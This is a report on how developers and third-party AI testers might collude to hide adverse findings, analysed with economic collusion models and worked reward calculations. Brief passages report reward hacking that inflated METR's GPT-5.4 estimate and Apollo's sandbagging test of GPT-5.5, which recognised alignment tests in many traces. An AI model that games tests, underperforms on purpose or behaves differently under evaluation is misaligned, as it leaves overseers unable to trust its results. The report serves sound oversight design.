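# Hard evidence in AI testing: making it difficult for testers to hide what they find

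## What a tester can hide, and what makes a finding hard evidence

In third-party testing of AI models, an organisation outside the developer measures what a model can do and how it behaves, usually shortly before release. Testers look especially for dangerous capabilities, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. A bad result can lead the developer to add safeguards or postpone a launch, so the developer has a reason to want the result kept private.

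The developer builds the model, the tester examines it, and the regulator is the public body that relies on the tester's account to decide whether the developer must do anything more. Economists studied this arrangement long before frontier AI existed, calling the three parties the agent, the supervisor and the principal. They worry that the developer and tester may make a side deal, a hidden agreement in which the developer rewards the tester for suppressing an adverse finding. Suppression means keeping the finding from the regulator, by silence or by destroying the record. How easily the developer and tester can do this depends on what the finding consists of and who holds copies.

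### One test, stage by stage

In April 2026 SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures the biological capabilities of AI models, tested two checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release. It had access from 2 to 9 April with the filter on biological content off, so the testers could see what the model could do without it. On tests of expert-level knowledge, the model beat every human expert score. It also did well on agentic tasks, where a model works through a job in steps using tools, but those results were less conclusive. Producing a result like this takes seven stages.

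The first is the choice of model version, because only the developer knows for certain which version is answering. *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on a later OpenAI model, presents SecureBio's results for a checkpoint "stated to be" the representative launch candidate. SecureBio had only the developer's word for this. A developer could supply a better-behaved version than the one it means to sell, or not mention a riskier one that it uses internally. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls the second problem "portfolio blindness", where an audit can be right about the flagship product but miss another, more dangerous system.

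The next stage is the task set, which the tester usually writes and keeps. SecureBio withholds some tasks from every outside party and does not give firms the solutions to its private tests. The questions are harder to protect. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes, in its account of a pilot audit at Google, that prompts sent through a model owner's API (the interface for outside software) arrive in readable form. The developer therefore sees the questions but not the answer key. At this stage, the tester could hide tasks that it dropped after seeing how the model did on them.

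Elicitation is the prompting, tools and computing effort that testers use to bring out a model's full ability, and it can change a result substantially. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, on simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. A tester that stopped at 10 million would have honestly reported a lower figure. The tester holds the record of these settings, but the developer influences them through its advice and the access it grants. A report that omits the settings can hide how weak the test was.

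Each attempt at a task leaves a trajectory, the full record of prompts, model outputs, tool calls and their results. The tester normally holds this record because the tester runs the software around the model. The exchange with the model also passes through the developer's servers, and the developer may keep a copy unless the two sides have agreed otherwise. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), for example, lists "zero-data retention where needed" among the terms of access. The developer also decides whether a tester sees the model's intermediate reasoning. A tester could withhold one alarming trajectory out of a large batch, or the whole batch.

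Two honest scorers can turn the same trajectories into different numbers. OpenAI describes how METR, a nonprofit that measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own, first estimated about 13 hours for GPT-5.4. METR's reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, meaning that the model had exploited a shortcut in the test. Excluding those runs lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. METR disclosed the adjustment, but a reader given only one of the numbers would not have known that there was a choice to make.

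Most people outside the developer see only the summary figure, often in the developer's own "system card" or model report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared such documents with STREAM, a list of what reports on chemical or biological testing should disclose. It found that the report on OpenAI's o3 met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part for one test, and 8 of 22 for another. The best-documented test in the report on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro met 5 of 19, and the best in the report on Anthropic's Opus 4 met 11 of 23. Those are 2025 models and practice may have improved since, but gaps like these could allow a developer to leave out an awkward result without writing anything false.

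The risk conclusion comes last, for example that a model would or would not give a novice material help towards a weapon. A tester can mislead here by choosing what to mention. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if it understood that high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly. OpenAI reports that Apollo also found moderate or stronger signs, in the reasoning traces of 52% of those samples, that the model recognised an alignment test. A report that gave only the first result would be accurate but too reassuring.

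### Hard evidence and soft information

Hard evidence is anything a third party can verify. Its holder can withhold it but cannot invent it. Soft information is what a tester believes or concludes but cannot prove to others. A tester's conclusion about risk is soft, and so is their opinion that the elicitation was good enough. Task sets, settings and trajectories seem to be hard evidence, because they are files that other people can open and read.

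A trajectory stored as an ordinary text file is not automatically hard evidence, because a tester could write an alarming exchange that no model ever produced. It becomes hard evidence when someone else can confirm that the tested version of the model produced the output, perhaps by comparing the file with the developer's server log or by running the same prompts again. Whether a file is hard evidence therefore depends on whether the testing arrangement allows such a check.

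This kind of proof also works better for adverse findings than for clean results. An adverse finding is usually a claim that something happened, such as the model producing a working attack on a piece of software on a given day with a given prompt. One authentic trajectory can establish that, and a specialist can check whether the attack works without having to trust the tester. A clean result is a claim that no reasonable effort would produce such an attack, and no number of failed attempts can fully prove that. OpenAI accepts this limit when it advises that a score still rising with the budget should count only as a lower bound.

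### Four acts that are easily confused

The simplest way for a tester to hide a finding is to leave it out of the report, or not report at all. The tester doesn't have to forge or delete anything, but the record still exists, and a later inspection or an unhappy employee could reveal it.

Destroying the record removes that exposure but takes more work, because somebody has to delete the files and every backup, and the developer may have to clear its own logs too. Zero data retention protects the tester's questions from the developer, but it can also leave the tester with the only copy of the trajectories.

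A tester that expects a bad result can avoid finding it by skipping the task, or by trying it with so small a budget that the model fails. Rules about handing over records can't prevent this, because the bad result was never recorded, and to outsiders it looks the same as an honest shortage of time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes an honest shortage in 2026. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model but gave it four, and SecureBio narrowed its assessment. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of independent testing, at least 20 business days are often necessary. SecureBio disclosed all this itself. If it hadn't, outsiders could not have known whether it dropped the work for lack of time or as a favour.

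Unlike hiding a result, inventing a clean or damning score is possible only with soft information, meaning information nobody can check. When the evidence is hard, the regulator can rely on whatever it receives, and its remaining problem is the evidence it doesn't receive.

If the regulator knew that there was a finding to report, a tester's silence would show that the tester was hiding it, but the regulator usually does not know. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 20 in every 100 models would produce an adverse finding under a proper test, and that testers suppress half of those findings. The regulator receives 10 adverse reports and hears nothing bad about the other 90 models, 10 of which have a hidden problem. Even if it guessed that proportion correctly, it could not tell which 10, and if it punished silence it would punish 80 honest testers along with the 10 dishonest ones. If testers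 suppressed every adverse finding, the regulator would know no more than before the testing began. This is why economists have studied paying testers to hand over adverse evidence, and how large the payment must be.

### Who hires the tester, and on what terms

In the standard economic models, the regulator hires the supervisor and sets its pay. In frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, the developer generally picks the tester. Brundage and colleagues, who reviewed practice as of December 2025, found that evaluations typically ran under custom, confidential contracts between the two, whose terms regulators and the public rarely saw. They also found that developers could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that used non-public information. Most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user, and some system cards did not name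 the outside testers.

Public authority over AI testing is limited, at least in the United States. The federal government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, works through "voluntary agreements" with developers, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026). NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no law yet required third-party evaluation of AI models, and that the European Union's AI Act recommends it but does not require it. California has gone a little further. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reported in October 2026 that the state's governor had just signed one law on standards for "independent verification organizations" and another setting up a registry of evaluators.

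Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, a tester must submit its work to OpenAI and obtain written approval before any publication or disclosure. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement. Unreleased models include individual versions and snapshots, so a bad result from a checkpoint that never shipped could stay confidential even after a later one is released. OpenAI says it reviews the work for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it points to reports by METR, Apollo and others that were published after such a review. One excerpt also lets the tester make disclosures that a law or court order requires, so a legal duty to report could override the need for approval.

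Some testers publish their own terms limiting developers' control over their reports. SecureBio lets developers read its reports in advance and flag confidential business information, but does not let them redact unfavourable findings. The outcome of a dispute would depend on the contract between the tester and the developer.

Testers' dependence on developers for access is more worrying than payment, because without access they have nothing to test. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and states that no payment depends on the result. METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments, though developers do supply it with model access and tokens. NPR reported METR's disclosure that this access gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies. A side deal therefore need not involve a bribe. The developer can invite back only the discreet testers, without either side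 saying anything about it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to her that they watch their words, "because we want them to let us back in." Her account is second-hand and she did not name the evaluators, but it describes the same incentive.

Business ties can also give testers a reason to hide what they find. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside Anthropic with employee-like access. Accenture already had an arrangement with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses. According to NPR, neither company addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press release.

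The concern that developers might buy testers' silence rests on incentives like these, not on a proven case. NPR described haste, unequal bargaining power and overlapping interests, but no tester caught taking payment to hide a finding. That is weak reassurance because, as Brundage and colleagues point out, public information rarely shows whether negative findings "were softened or withheld".

Testers do publish bad news. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) counted 1,120 findings in 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and classed 211 as adverse and potentially hazardous. The count cannot include findings that testers kept to themselves. Of 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk, 154 had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record, though some companies may have acted without saying so.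 A developer that can let a published finding pass without visible consequence has little reason to pay to suppress it, but it has much more reason once a regulator can delay a launch because of the finding.

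## What it costs to stop a tester suppressing hard evidence

A developer facing a costly delay might pay a tester to keep quiet, but it would not pay more than the delay would cost. A regulator can use this limit to estimate how much to offer the tester for reporting. The collusion-proof reward is the smallest payment for an adverse finding that makes every side deal unprofitable. It depends mainly on how much the developer gains from the tester's silence and how much of that gain it can secretly pass to the tester.

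### Tirole's model

Jean Tirole published the standard model of this problem in 1986. In it, a principal pays an agent to do some work, and a supervisor finds out things about the work that the principal cannot see. The working paper that preceded the article, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), uses the example of a factory engineer who checks a sample of a worker's pieces and reports how many are faulty. If the engineer cannot take secret payments, the owner can pay her a flat wage. She then gains nothing by lying, so the owner can tie the worker's pay to her count. If she can take secret payments, the flat wage also gives her nothing to lose by lying, so the worker can get a better count from her in return for a small favour.

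Because the engineer in the working paper can forge a good count, Tirole concluded that an owner who saw only the delivered goods would not hire her. The 1986 model gives the supervisor less freedom to lie. The agent knows how productive it is, and the supervisor either obtains proof of this or finds nothing. This evidence is hard, and the principal would ask to see proof of any finding, so the supervisor can lie only by saying she has none.

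Suppose a government wants a million units of something and a contractor's costs are either $6 or $8 a unit. Without proof that costs are low, the government has to offer $8, because a high-cost contractor would refuse less. A low-cost contractor then makes a $2 million profit. If a supervisor gives the government proof that costs are low, it pays only $6 a unit, so a low-cost contractor would pay her up to $2 million to hide that proof.

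One remedy is for the government to pay the supervisor at least $2 million whenever she produces proof. The reward uses up everything that the proof saves, but the government can lower her basic salary to compensate. If she finds proof one time in four, the rewards average $500,000 per contract, and a supervisor who didn't mind risk would accept $500,000 less in salary. Tirole assumed that she does mind risk, so she would accept only a smaller cut, and the difference is what it costs the government to prevent the deal. A supervisor whose salary started below $500,000 could not take the full cut either.

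The government can also reduce what the contractor gains from silence. If it orders only 600,000 units whenever it receives no proof, a low-cost contractor gains $1.2 million from a hidden finding, and the reward can fall to the same amount. But the government then also buys 400,000 fewer units from contractors whose costs really are high and who have hidden nothing. An AI regulator could similarly require certain safeguards for every model, whatever the tester reports. Hiding a finding would then save the developer less, but developers of harmless models would have to pay for the safeguards too.

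Despite these costs, the principal profits from employing the supervisor if her evidence is hard. Baliga summarizes the 1986 result this way in *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information*, and argues that she can be worth employing even when her evidence is soft.

No court would enforce a promise to hide evidence, so the model has to assume that the two parties keep their word. Tirole thought that repeated dealings usually explain why they do. He also expected most secret payments to take forms other than money, because money can serve as evidence of the deal. Defence contractors, for example, hire officials they have dealt with and can always say they hired them for their talent. The agent also knows what it did, so it can tell whether the supervisor covered for it, while the principal can hardly tell whether she was loyal.

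Tirole suggested limiting how long supervisors and agents know each other, as organisations do when they rotate staff or bring in consultants. Rotating AI testers would make it harder for a developer to reward discretion with repeat invitations. But Tirole acknowledged that consultants are expensive and often see less than insiders do. Similarly, a tester new to a developer's systems would need some of its few days of access to learn how they work.

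### Evidence about conduct is cheaper to protect

In Tirole's model, the supervisor looks for a fact about the agent that doesn't depend on what the agent does. The economist Anke Kessler studied a supervisor who looks for evidence of the agent's effort. In *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (2000), Kessler proves that if this evidence is hard, the possibility of collusion doesn't raise the principal's costs above what they would be with an incorruptible supervisor.

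The result holds without enormous fines. In an earlier working paper, *Optimal Monitoring in Hierarchical Relationships*, Kessler (1997) assumes that the supervisor and agent have limited wealth and that the principal cannot impose unlimited punishments. Kessler still finds that the principal can reach the best possible outcome if monitoring is precise enough. The 2000 article states that the result on collusion holds whatever kind of penalty the agent faces.

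A closely related model explains why. In *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information* (Angelucci and Russo, 2012), a supervisor sometimes learns for certain whether the agent worked hard. She may obtain proof that the agent slacked, but only if the agent did slack.

Suppose working hard costs the agent $1 million and the supervisor catches slacking half the time. The principal must make the agent lose at least $2 million whenever the supervisor proves it slacked, so that the expected loss is at least the $1 million saved by slacking. If the penalty is $2 million, an agent caught slacking would pay the supervisor up to that much to hide the proof, so the principal promises her $2 million for handing it over. The agent now expects her to report what she finds and has no reason to slack. If the agent works hard, there is no proof of slacking and the principal never has to pay the reward.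 In Tirole's case, the principal does have to pay, because some contractors have low costs and the supervisor will sometimes prove that they do.

The promise is free only if the evidence never implicates a diligent agent. If one diligent agent in 20 produced something that looked like proof of slacking, the reward would cost an average of $100,000 per agent. That is still cheap, but the cost rises with the error rate, and the agents who lost $2 million by mistake could fairly complain.

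AI testing involves both kinds of evidence. Whether a developer installed a promised filter, or gave the tester the version it plans to sell, is a question of conduct. A regulator could promise a large reward for proof of a breach and, if that deterred breaches, seldom pay it. A dangerous capability is closer to Tirole's hidden fact. It can emerge in training even when the developer follows every rule, so testers will keep making adverse findings and the regulator will have to keep paying for them. Kessler concludes that a principal does strictly better by monitoring the agent's actions than by auditing what the agent privately knows. An AI regulator cannot rely on monitoring actions alone, because an honest developer's model can still help someone build a weapon.

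### When hiding the finding means destroying it

In all these models, the supervisor hides evidence by staying silent, which costs nothing and carries no risk. A tester of AI models may also have to destroy records, and may get caught. The condition below is this report's own extension of the models to allow for both possibilities.

Let G be the developer's gain if the finding stays hidden, and k the value to the tester of each dollar the developer spends on the deal. The regulator offers the tester a reward w for reporting. Destroying the evidence costs the tester c, and the regulator detects the destruction with probability q. If it does, it imposes a penalty FT on the tester and FD on the developer. The tester and the developer care only about their average gains and losses.

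The developer will spend at most G − q·FD on the deal, because it has to allow for the penalty it may face. That sum is worth k(G − q·FD) to the tester. By accepting it, the tester gives up w, spends c and expects to lose q·FT on average. No deal pays when

w + c + q·FT ≥ k(G − q·FD)

The collusion-proof reward is the smallest w that satisfies this, or zero if the other terms are already large enough. The factor k has a precedent in Angelucci and Russo, who assume that a supervisor receives less than a dollar for each dollar the agent secretly sends. For example, a developer that has to disguise a payment as consultancy work may spend two dollars to deliver a benefit worth one.

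Suppose the developer gains $10 million if the evidence is suppressed, and k = 0.5. If silence is free and undetectable, the tester can receive a benefit worth at most $5 million, so the reward must be $5 million. Suppose instead that destroying the evidence costs the tester $200,000, that the regulator detects it 40% of the time, and that the penalties are $2 million for the tester and $10 million for the developer. The developer's expected penalty is $4 million, so it will spend no more than $6 million, which is worth $3 million to the tester. The tester's own cost and expected penalty total $1 million, so the reward needs to be only $2 million. The table shows this example and some variations, in millions of dollars.

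| Case | Most the developer would spend | Value to the tester | Tester's cost and expected penalty | Reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence is free and undetectable | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Destruction costs 0.2, with 40% detection | 6 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Same, with about 69% detection | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 40% detection, payments lose no value (k = 1) | 6 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 40% detection, developer gains 50 | 46 | 23 | 1 | 22 |

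With the original figures, raising the chance of detection by ten percentage points lowers the reward by $700,000. Most of this comes from the developer's penalty, which is five times as large as the tester's. Per dollar, though, penalizing the tester works better. At 40% detection, adding $1 million to the tester's penalty lowers the reward by $400,000, while adding it to the developer's lowers the reward by only $200,000, because the developer's penalty affects the tester only by reducing the bribe. However, the developer can usually pay a large fine, while a small nonprofit tester may not be able to, and raising a fine beyond what the tester can pay adds no deterrence.

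The last row of the table is the most troubling for frontier AI, where a delayed launch could cost far more than $10 million. With a gain of $50 million and the penalties unchanged, the regulator would need to offer a reward of $17.8 million even if detection were certain. Penalties therefore have to rise with the developer's gain. If a developer caught hiding a finding faced a penalty equal to its $50 million gain, the reward needed at 40% detection would be $14 million.

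The cost of destroying a record helps the regulator only if leaving the finding out of the report is not enough to hide it. A tester who knows that nobody will open its files can stay silent, keep the record and pay nothing for deletion. The regulator must then still offer the full $5 million. If an inspector had a 50% chance of finding the undeleted record, the reward needed to prevent silence would fall to $1.5 million under the same penalties. The tester and developer would then do better to destroy the record, with a 40% risk of being caught, and the regulator would have to offer $2 million to prevent that. The reward must always be large enough to prevent the cheapest method of hiding available to them. Complete logs and repeated test runs can raise the risk of being caught with either method.

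The value of k is also less certain than the example suggests. A developer might give up almost nothing by inviting a tester to test a future model, yet the invitation could be worth a great deal to a tester whose work depends on access. k is then greater than one, and the reward needed can exceed the developer's whole gain. This effect is limited because a developer can't hand out more access than it has, and a tester with several clients will value any one invitation less. But a regulator that assumed k = 0.5 because bribery is awkward would be considering only money, whereas Tirole expected bribes to take the form of favours.

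The regulator also has to budget for the rewards it will actually pay. If 20 of every 100 models produce an adverse finding, as in the earlier illustration, a $5 million reward costs $100 million per hundred models and a $2 million reward costs $40 million. The regulator could recover part of this through lower basic fees, as in Tirole's model. Some of the money will go to testers who would have reported anyway. *Incentive Design in Three Level Hierarchies Under Moral Hazard* (Açıkgöz 2018), a master's thesis that reviews this literature, describes a 1996 model by Kofman and Lawarrée in which the principal cannot tell honest supervisors from dishonest ones. Because it has to reward both, it sometimes does better to tolerate some collusion. Açıkgöz's own analysis favours preventing collusion, but it assumes that the principal wants the agent to work hard at any price. That assumption probably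 fits a regulator worried about catastrophic misuse better than it fits an ordinary employer.

### How far published work supports the extension

The closest published treatment of costly destruction is a work of legal scholarship, Sanchirico's *Evidence Tampering* (2004), which includes a mathematical model of the decision to destroy evidence and considers how strictly the law should police it. His definition of tampering includes bribing witnesses not to testify, which resembles a side deal. He also argues that the law should judge anti-tampering rules by their effect on everyday behaviour as well as by whether they help courts find the truth. Enforcement stops some people from tampering and acts like a tax on whatever the rest are covering up. In the terms used above, a developer that goes ahead with a deal faces an expected penalty of q·FD, so it gains less from having a dangerous result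 to hide.

Sanchirico's work therefore supports treating destruction as a choice that costs and penalties can influence. It offers less support for the full condition, because he writes about parties to a lawsuit, who mostly tamper with evidence in their own interest. A lawsuit has no hired supervisor whom the court can pay to report, so w and k have no clear counterpart. Kofman and Lawarrée do model a supervisor, in a 1993 paper that Açıkgöz also reviews, and add an outside auditor who checks on the supervisor and never takes bribes. They find that it may be best to send in this auditor at random, even though an outsider may understand the job less well. The chance of an audit resembles the detection probability q, but the supervisor in their model, as Açıkgöz describes it, has no record to destroy.

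Sanchirico (2006) examined how efforts to avoid detection affect deterrence and social cost. The condition gives one reason to expect such effects. If a regulator responds to adverse findings more severely, say with a delay that costs the developer $20 million instead of $10 million, the developer would pay more to hide one. At k = 0.5, the collusion-proof reward rises by $5 million, so a regulator that makes the consequences tougher also has to protect the evidence better at the same time.

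### Agreements not to look

In the cases so far, the tester already had a finding to hide. A developer can avoid the risks of destroying evidence by paying the tester not to look before any finding exists. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added this kind of deal to Tirole's model, along with a cost of supervision. The agent pays the supervisor to stop monitoring, so she has no evidence to hide and files an empty report.

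Such deals attract both sides because the developer avoids exposure and the tester saves the effort of testing. In the earlier example, suppose that a proper test costs the tester $500,000 and has a 20% chance of producing an adverse finding. Suppose also that the tester receives its basic fee whether or not it looks, and that nobody can detect the agreement. Not testing gives the developer a 20% chance of gaining $10 million, so it would spend up to $2 million on the deal, which is worth $1 million to the tester. The tester would also save $500,000 but give up a 20% chance of the reward for an adverse finding. To prevent the deal, 20% of the reward must therefore be at least $1.5 million, which means a reward of at least $7.5 million.

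This is more than the $5 million that the regulator needed when the tester risked nothing by staying silent, and nearly four times the $2 million that was enough once destroying records became risky. At $2 million, a tester who cared only about money would skip the test even if nobody offered a bribe, because the test would cost $500,000 and bring in an expected $400,000 in rewards. Better detection of destroyed records allows a regulator to pay less for findings, but paying less weakens the tester's reason to look for them.

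The extra reward is the cost of the test divided by its chance of finding something, which is $2.5 million in the example. A test that cost $50,000 and had a 50% chance of finding a problem would add only $100,000. Bac and Küçükşenel reach a similar conclusion in their model, where the principal can ignore agreements not to look if supervision is cheap and likely to produce information. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (2005), the working-paper version, states that in some circumstances the principal can instead ignore deals made after the finding.

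Açıkgöz, a former thesis student of Mehmet Baç, the first of those two authors, is less optimistic. In his model the agent's effort is hidden, and the supervisor can find hard evidence of either that effort or the resulting output. He finds that a contract that prevents deals after monitoring may not prevent deals before it, and vice versa, so the principal has to check for both. The principal's task is simpler in one respect, because paying the supervisor enough to prevent an agreement not to look also gives her a reason to do her job.

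Açıkgöz's formulas show how much the additional protection can cost. Suppose that effort costs the agent 1 unit and monitoring costs the supervisor 0.1, that monitoring produces evidence half the time, and that hard work leads to high output 80% of the time. If the supervisor monitors output, preventing deals made after the finding costs the principal 2.5 units in expected wages. Also preventing advance deals between the agent and supervisor raises the cost to 3.6 units. Açıkgöz reports that the cost doubles for some values. He also finds that monitoring effort is more efficient than monitoring output when the same technology works equally well for both, which fits Kessler's preference for watching what agents do.

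Legal scholars have faced the same problem. Sanchirico counts preventing the creation of a document as a form of tampering, and he discusses critics who complain that sanctions push tampering "upstream", away from the lawsuit and towards the original events. He thinks this worry may be overdone, partly because it is hard to predict what a court will make of the evidence, so a party that gets rid of records early may lose some that would have helped it. This argument is weaker in AI testing. Nobody can fully prove a clean result, so a developer can still receive a reassuring report from a tester who never looked.

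An agreement not to look can be partial. A tester could run every task with too small a budget, and the trajectories it showed afterwards would all be real and reassuring.

Bac and Kucuksenel's remedy is to widen the gap between what the supervisor earns for evidence and what she earns for an empty report. A regulator can do this by raising the reward for evidence or lowering the fee for an empty report. A higher reward costs public money and may lead testers to chase findings that technically qualify but matter little. A lower fee mainly hurts testers who examined safe models and had nothing to report, and if it doesn't cover their costs, nobody will do the work.

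The basic fee could also depend on proof that the testing took place. A tester can prove, for instance, that it made 500 attempts under stated settings if someone else can authenticate the records. In the example, a tester that agreed not to look would then lose its fee as well as its chance of a reward. A fee of $1.1 million would reduce the reward needed from $7.5 million to $2 million, the same as for destruction. The tester could still make 500 half-hearted attempts, and a regulator would need to judge the settings to notice.

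## Whether soft evidence costs more to protect

The calculations so far assumed hard evidence, which a tester can hide but cannot invent. If soft evidence, which a tester can also invent, cost no more to protect, a regulator could ask the tester what it found instead of paying to authenticate test runs. Baliga showed in 1999 that in at least one standard case the principal does exactly as well with soft evidence as with hard. This contradicted Tirole, who thought in 1986 that a supervisor's soft information becomes useless once she colludes with the agent.

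### Asking both parties the same question

Baliga uses a simplified model that Tirole published in 1992. In the contractor example, costs are $6 or $8 a unit, and the government will buy either a million units or none. The supervisor sometimes learns that costs are low and otherwise learns nothing. She never makes a mistake, and the contractor knows what she has learned. Nobody minds risk, and the government cannot recover her reward by cutting her salary, because her pay cannot fall below zero. As before, k = 0.5, so a dollar of bribe is worth 50 cents to her.

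With hard evidence, the government pays the supervisor $1 million for proof of low costs. Hiding the proof would gain the contractor $2 million, but a bribe of that size would be worth only $1 million to her. If the evidence is soft, the same reward gives her a reason to report low costs even when she has learned nothing.

Baliga's solution is to question the contractor as well. The contractor and the supervisor must state at the same time whether the supervisor learned that costs are low or learned nothing. If both answer "low" and the contractor delivers, it receives $6 million and she receives $1 million. If both answer "nothing" and it delivers, it receives $8 million and she receives nothing. If their answers differ, or the contractor doesn't deliver, the government pays neither.

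Neither party gains by lying alone, because neither is paid if their answers differ. They don't gain by lying together either. Suppose she has learned that costs are low and both answer "nothing". The contractor makes an extra $2 million and can offer her all of it, but that would be worth only $1 million to her, which she would have earned by telling the truth. Now suppose she has learned nothing and both answer "low". She earns $1 million, but the contractor receives $2 million less, so she cannot make up its loss.

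The government gets the goods free if the answers differ after delivery, so it might bribe one party to contradict the other. Baliga therefore has the government forfeit a large sum whenever the answers differ.

If half of all contractors have low costs and the supervisor discovers half of those, the government spends an average of $7.75 million per contract, compared with $8 million without her. The saving is the same with hard or soft evidence, and with either kind it disappears if bribes lose no value, because the reward then has to rise to $2 million.

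The scheme has a weakness that Baliga's paper does not discuss. A supervisor who has learned that costs are low, but expects the contractor to answer "nothing", will not be paid whichever answer she gives. Both could therefore end up answering "nothing" every time, even without a bribe. Paying her a little when only she answers "low" wouldn't solve this, because she would then give that answer even when she had learned nothing.

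### When the supervisor can be wrong

Cont's *Monitoring with Collusion and the Value of Information* studies a supervisor who may judge an agent's productivity correctly, misjudge it or learn nothing. The agent can vary its effort, so the principal asks for more or less work depending on the supervisor's report. A productive agent profits most when the supervisor reports it as unproductive.

With hard evidence, the pair can only hide proof that the agent is productive, whereas with soft evidence they can replace it with a false report that the agent is unproductive. Cont argues that if the supervisor never made mistakes, nobody would believe such a report because it would contradict the agent's own account. Once honest mistakes are possible, a false report can pass for one. The principal must then pay more for the truth or rely less on the supervisor's reports, which makes hard evidence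 strictly better.

In Cont's model, a supervisor with soft evidence is worth employing only if more than 1/(2 − k) of her signals are correct. This threshold is about 67% when k = 0.5 and 83% when k = 0.8. If the evidence is hard and she costs nothing to employ, she only has to do better than chance.

Cont's formulas also show how much more value the principal keeps when evidence is hard. Suppose that half of agents are productive, that the others are about 70% as productive, that the supervisor gets a signal 80% of the time and that k = 0.5. When 90% of her signals are correct, the principal keeps about 76% of the benefit of an incorruptible supervisor if evidence is hard, but only 25% if it is soft. When 70% are correct, the principal keeps 79% if evidence is hard and less than 2% if it is soft.

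Cont finds that hard and soft evidence are equally good when signals are exact. Chiou (2017), in *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information*, finds that they are not if output can vary. A low-cost agent then gains more from a false report of high costs than from a report of nothing, and only soft evidence permits the false report. The agent can also avoid exposing the lie by producing what a high-cost agent would. Chiou's argument seems stronger here, so hard evidence may have an advantage even when the supervisor never makes a mistake.

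Errors can also make some collusion useful. Che, Huang and Zhang (2021), in *Supervisory Efficiency and Collusion in a Multiple-Agent Hierarchy*, modelled two workers whose supervisor sometimes wrongly sees a hard worker as idle. A bribe then corrects the mistake, and at intermediate levels of accuracy the employer does better by tolerating some bribes. This advantage disappears when there is only one worker, so it is of little use to a regulator dealing with one developer.

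### Which lie the agent wants to tell

Chiou's main argument is that making evidence hard helps only if it prevents a lie the agent wants to tell. In Baliga's example, the government pays $8 a unit unless it learns that costs are low. The contractor wants to hide that finding, which is possible even when the evidence is hard.

Suppose instead that the government offers $6 a unit and pays $8 only if the supervisor finds that costs are high. A low-cost contractor now wants her to invent that finding. If the evidence is hard, she can't, and the government gets honest reports without paying her a reward. If it is soft, she can, so the government has to pay her $1 million whenever she doesn't report high costs and the contractor delivers at $6 a unit. If half of contractors have high costs and she discovers this in half of those cases, the rewards cost at least as much as her reports are worth,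 so the government gains nothing by employing her.

If a developer may launch a model unless a tester reports a danger, the rule resembles Baliga's example. If the developer may not launch until a tester reports that the model is safe enough, the rule resembles Chiou's alternative, because a developer with an unsafe model would need the tester to report falsely that it is safe enough. Hard evidence would be most valuable under this second rule, although it could prove only that the tester made the attempts described in the report, not that the model is safe.

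The agent's other opportunities can also change which lie it wants to tell. Suppose a low-cost contractor could earn $3 million elsewhere, so it would need $9 million to take the job, while a high-cost contractor would accept $8 million. The high-cost contractor would then gain by passing as low-cost, but if the evidence is hard, it can't invent the proof. The nearest equivalent in AI may be a developer that wants a tester to exaggerate a model's abilities to impress customers. A regulator worried about hidden dangers has less reason to care about this kind of exaggeration.

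Chiou also considers a supervisor who hopes that another principal will hire her next. Employers in the model want supervisors who find things, so hiding evidence that the contractor's costs are low hurts her prospects, and she requires a larger bribe to do it. The principal can therefore pay a smaller reward, whether the evidence is hard or soft. But when a finding would help the contractor, her ambition gives her another reason to invent it. If the evidence is soft, the principal then does best to tell future employers nothing about her reports. In AI testing, the next employer is often a developer, which may prefer a tester who finds less, so career concerns could reduce the bribe needed to suppress a finding, even when the evidence is hard.

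Chiou suggests auditing mainly the reports that favour the agent. For an AI regulator with few specialists, that would mean checking reassuring reports more closely than alarming ones.

### When the parties don't know enough to collude

A side deal is harder to arrange if one party doesn't know what the other stands to gain. *Collusion, Delegation and Supervision with Soft Information* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort, 2003) models a supervisor who has only a soft hint about the agent's costs. Bribes lose no value when they change hands, but the supervisor has to propose the deal without knowing the agent's true costs.

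Suppose the supervisor's hint means that a contractor has a 75% chance of having low costs. The government would then order 600,000 units if the contractor turned out to have high costs, compared with 800,000 after the opposite hint. A low-cost contractor can make $2 a unit by passing as high-cost, so a false hint would raise its profit from $1.2 million to $1.6 million. The contractor would therefore pay the supervisor up to $400,000 to give the false hint.

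The government can pay her $400,000 if the contractor turns out to have low costs and charge her $1.2 million if it turns out to have high costs, which averages zero. She might want to report the false hint for high-cost contractors to escape the charge. But the larger order would make it more attractive for a low-cost contractor to pass as high-cost, so she would have to leave a low-cost contractor another $400,000. She must commit before learning which kind she faces, so she would expect to save $300,000 and lose $300,000.

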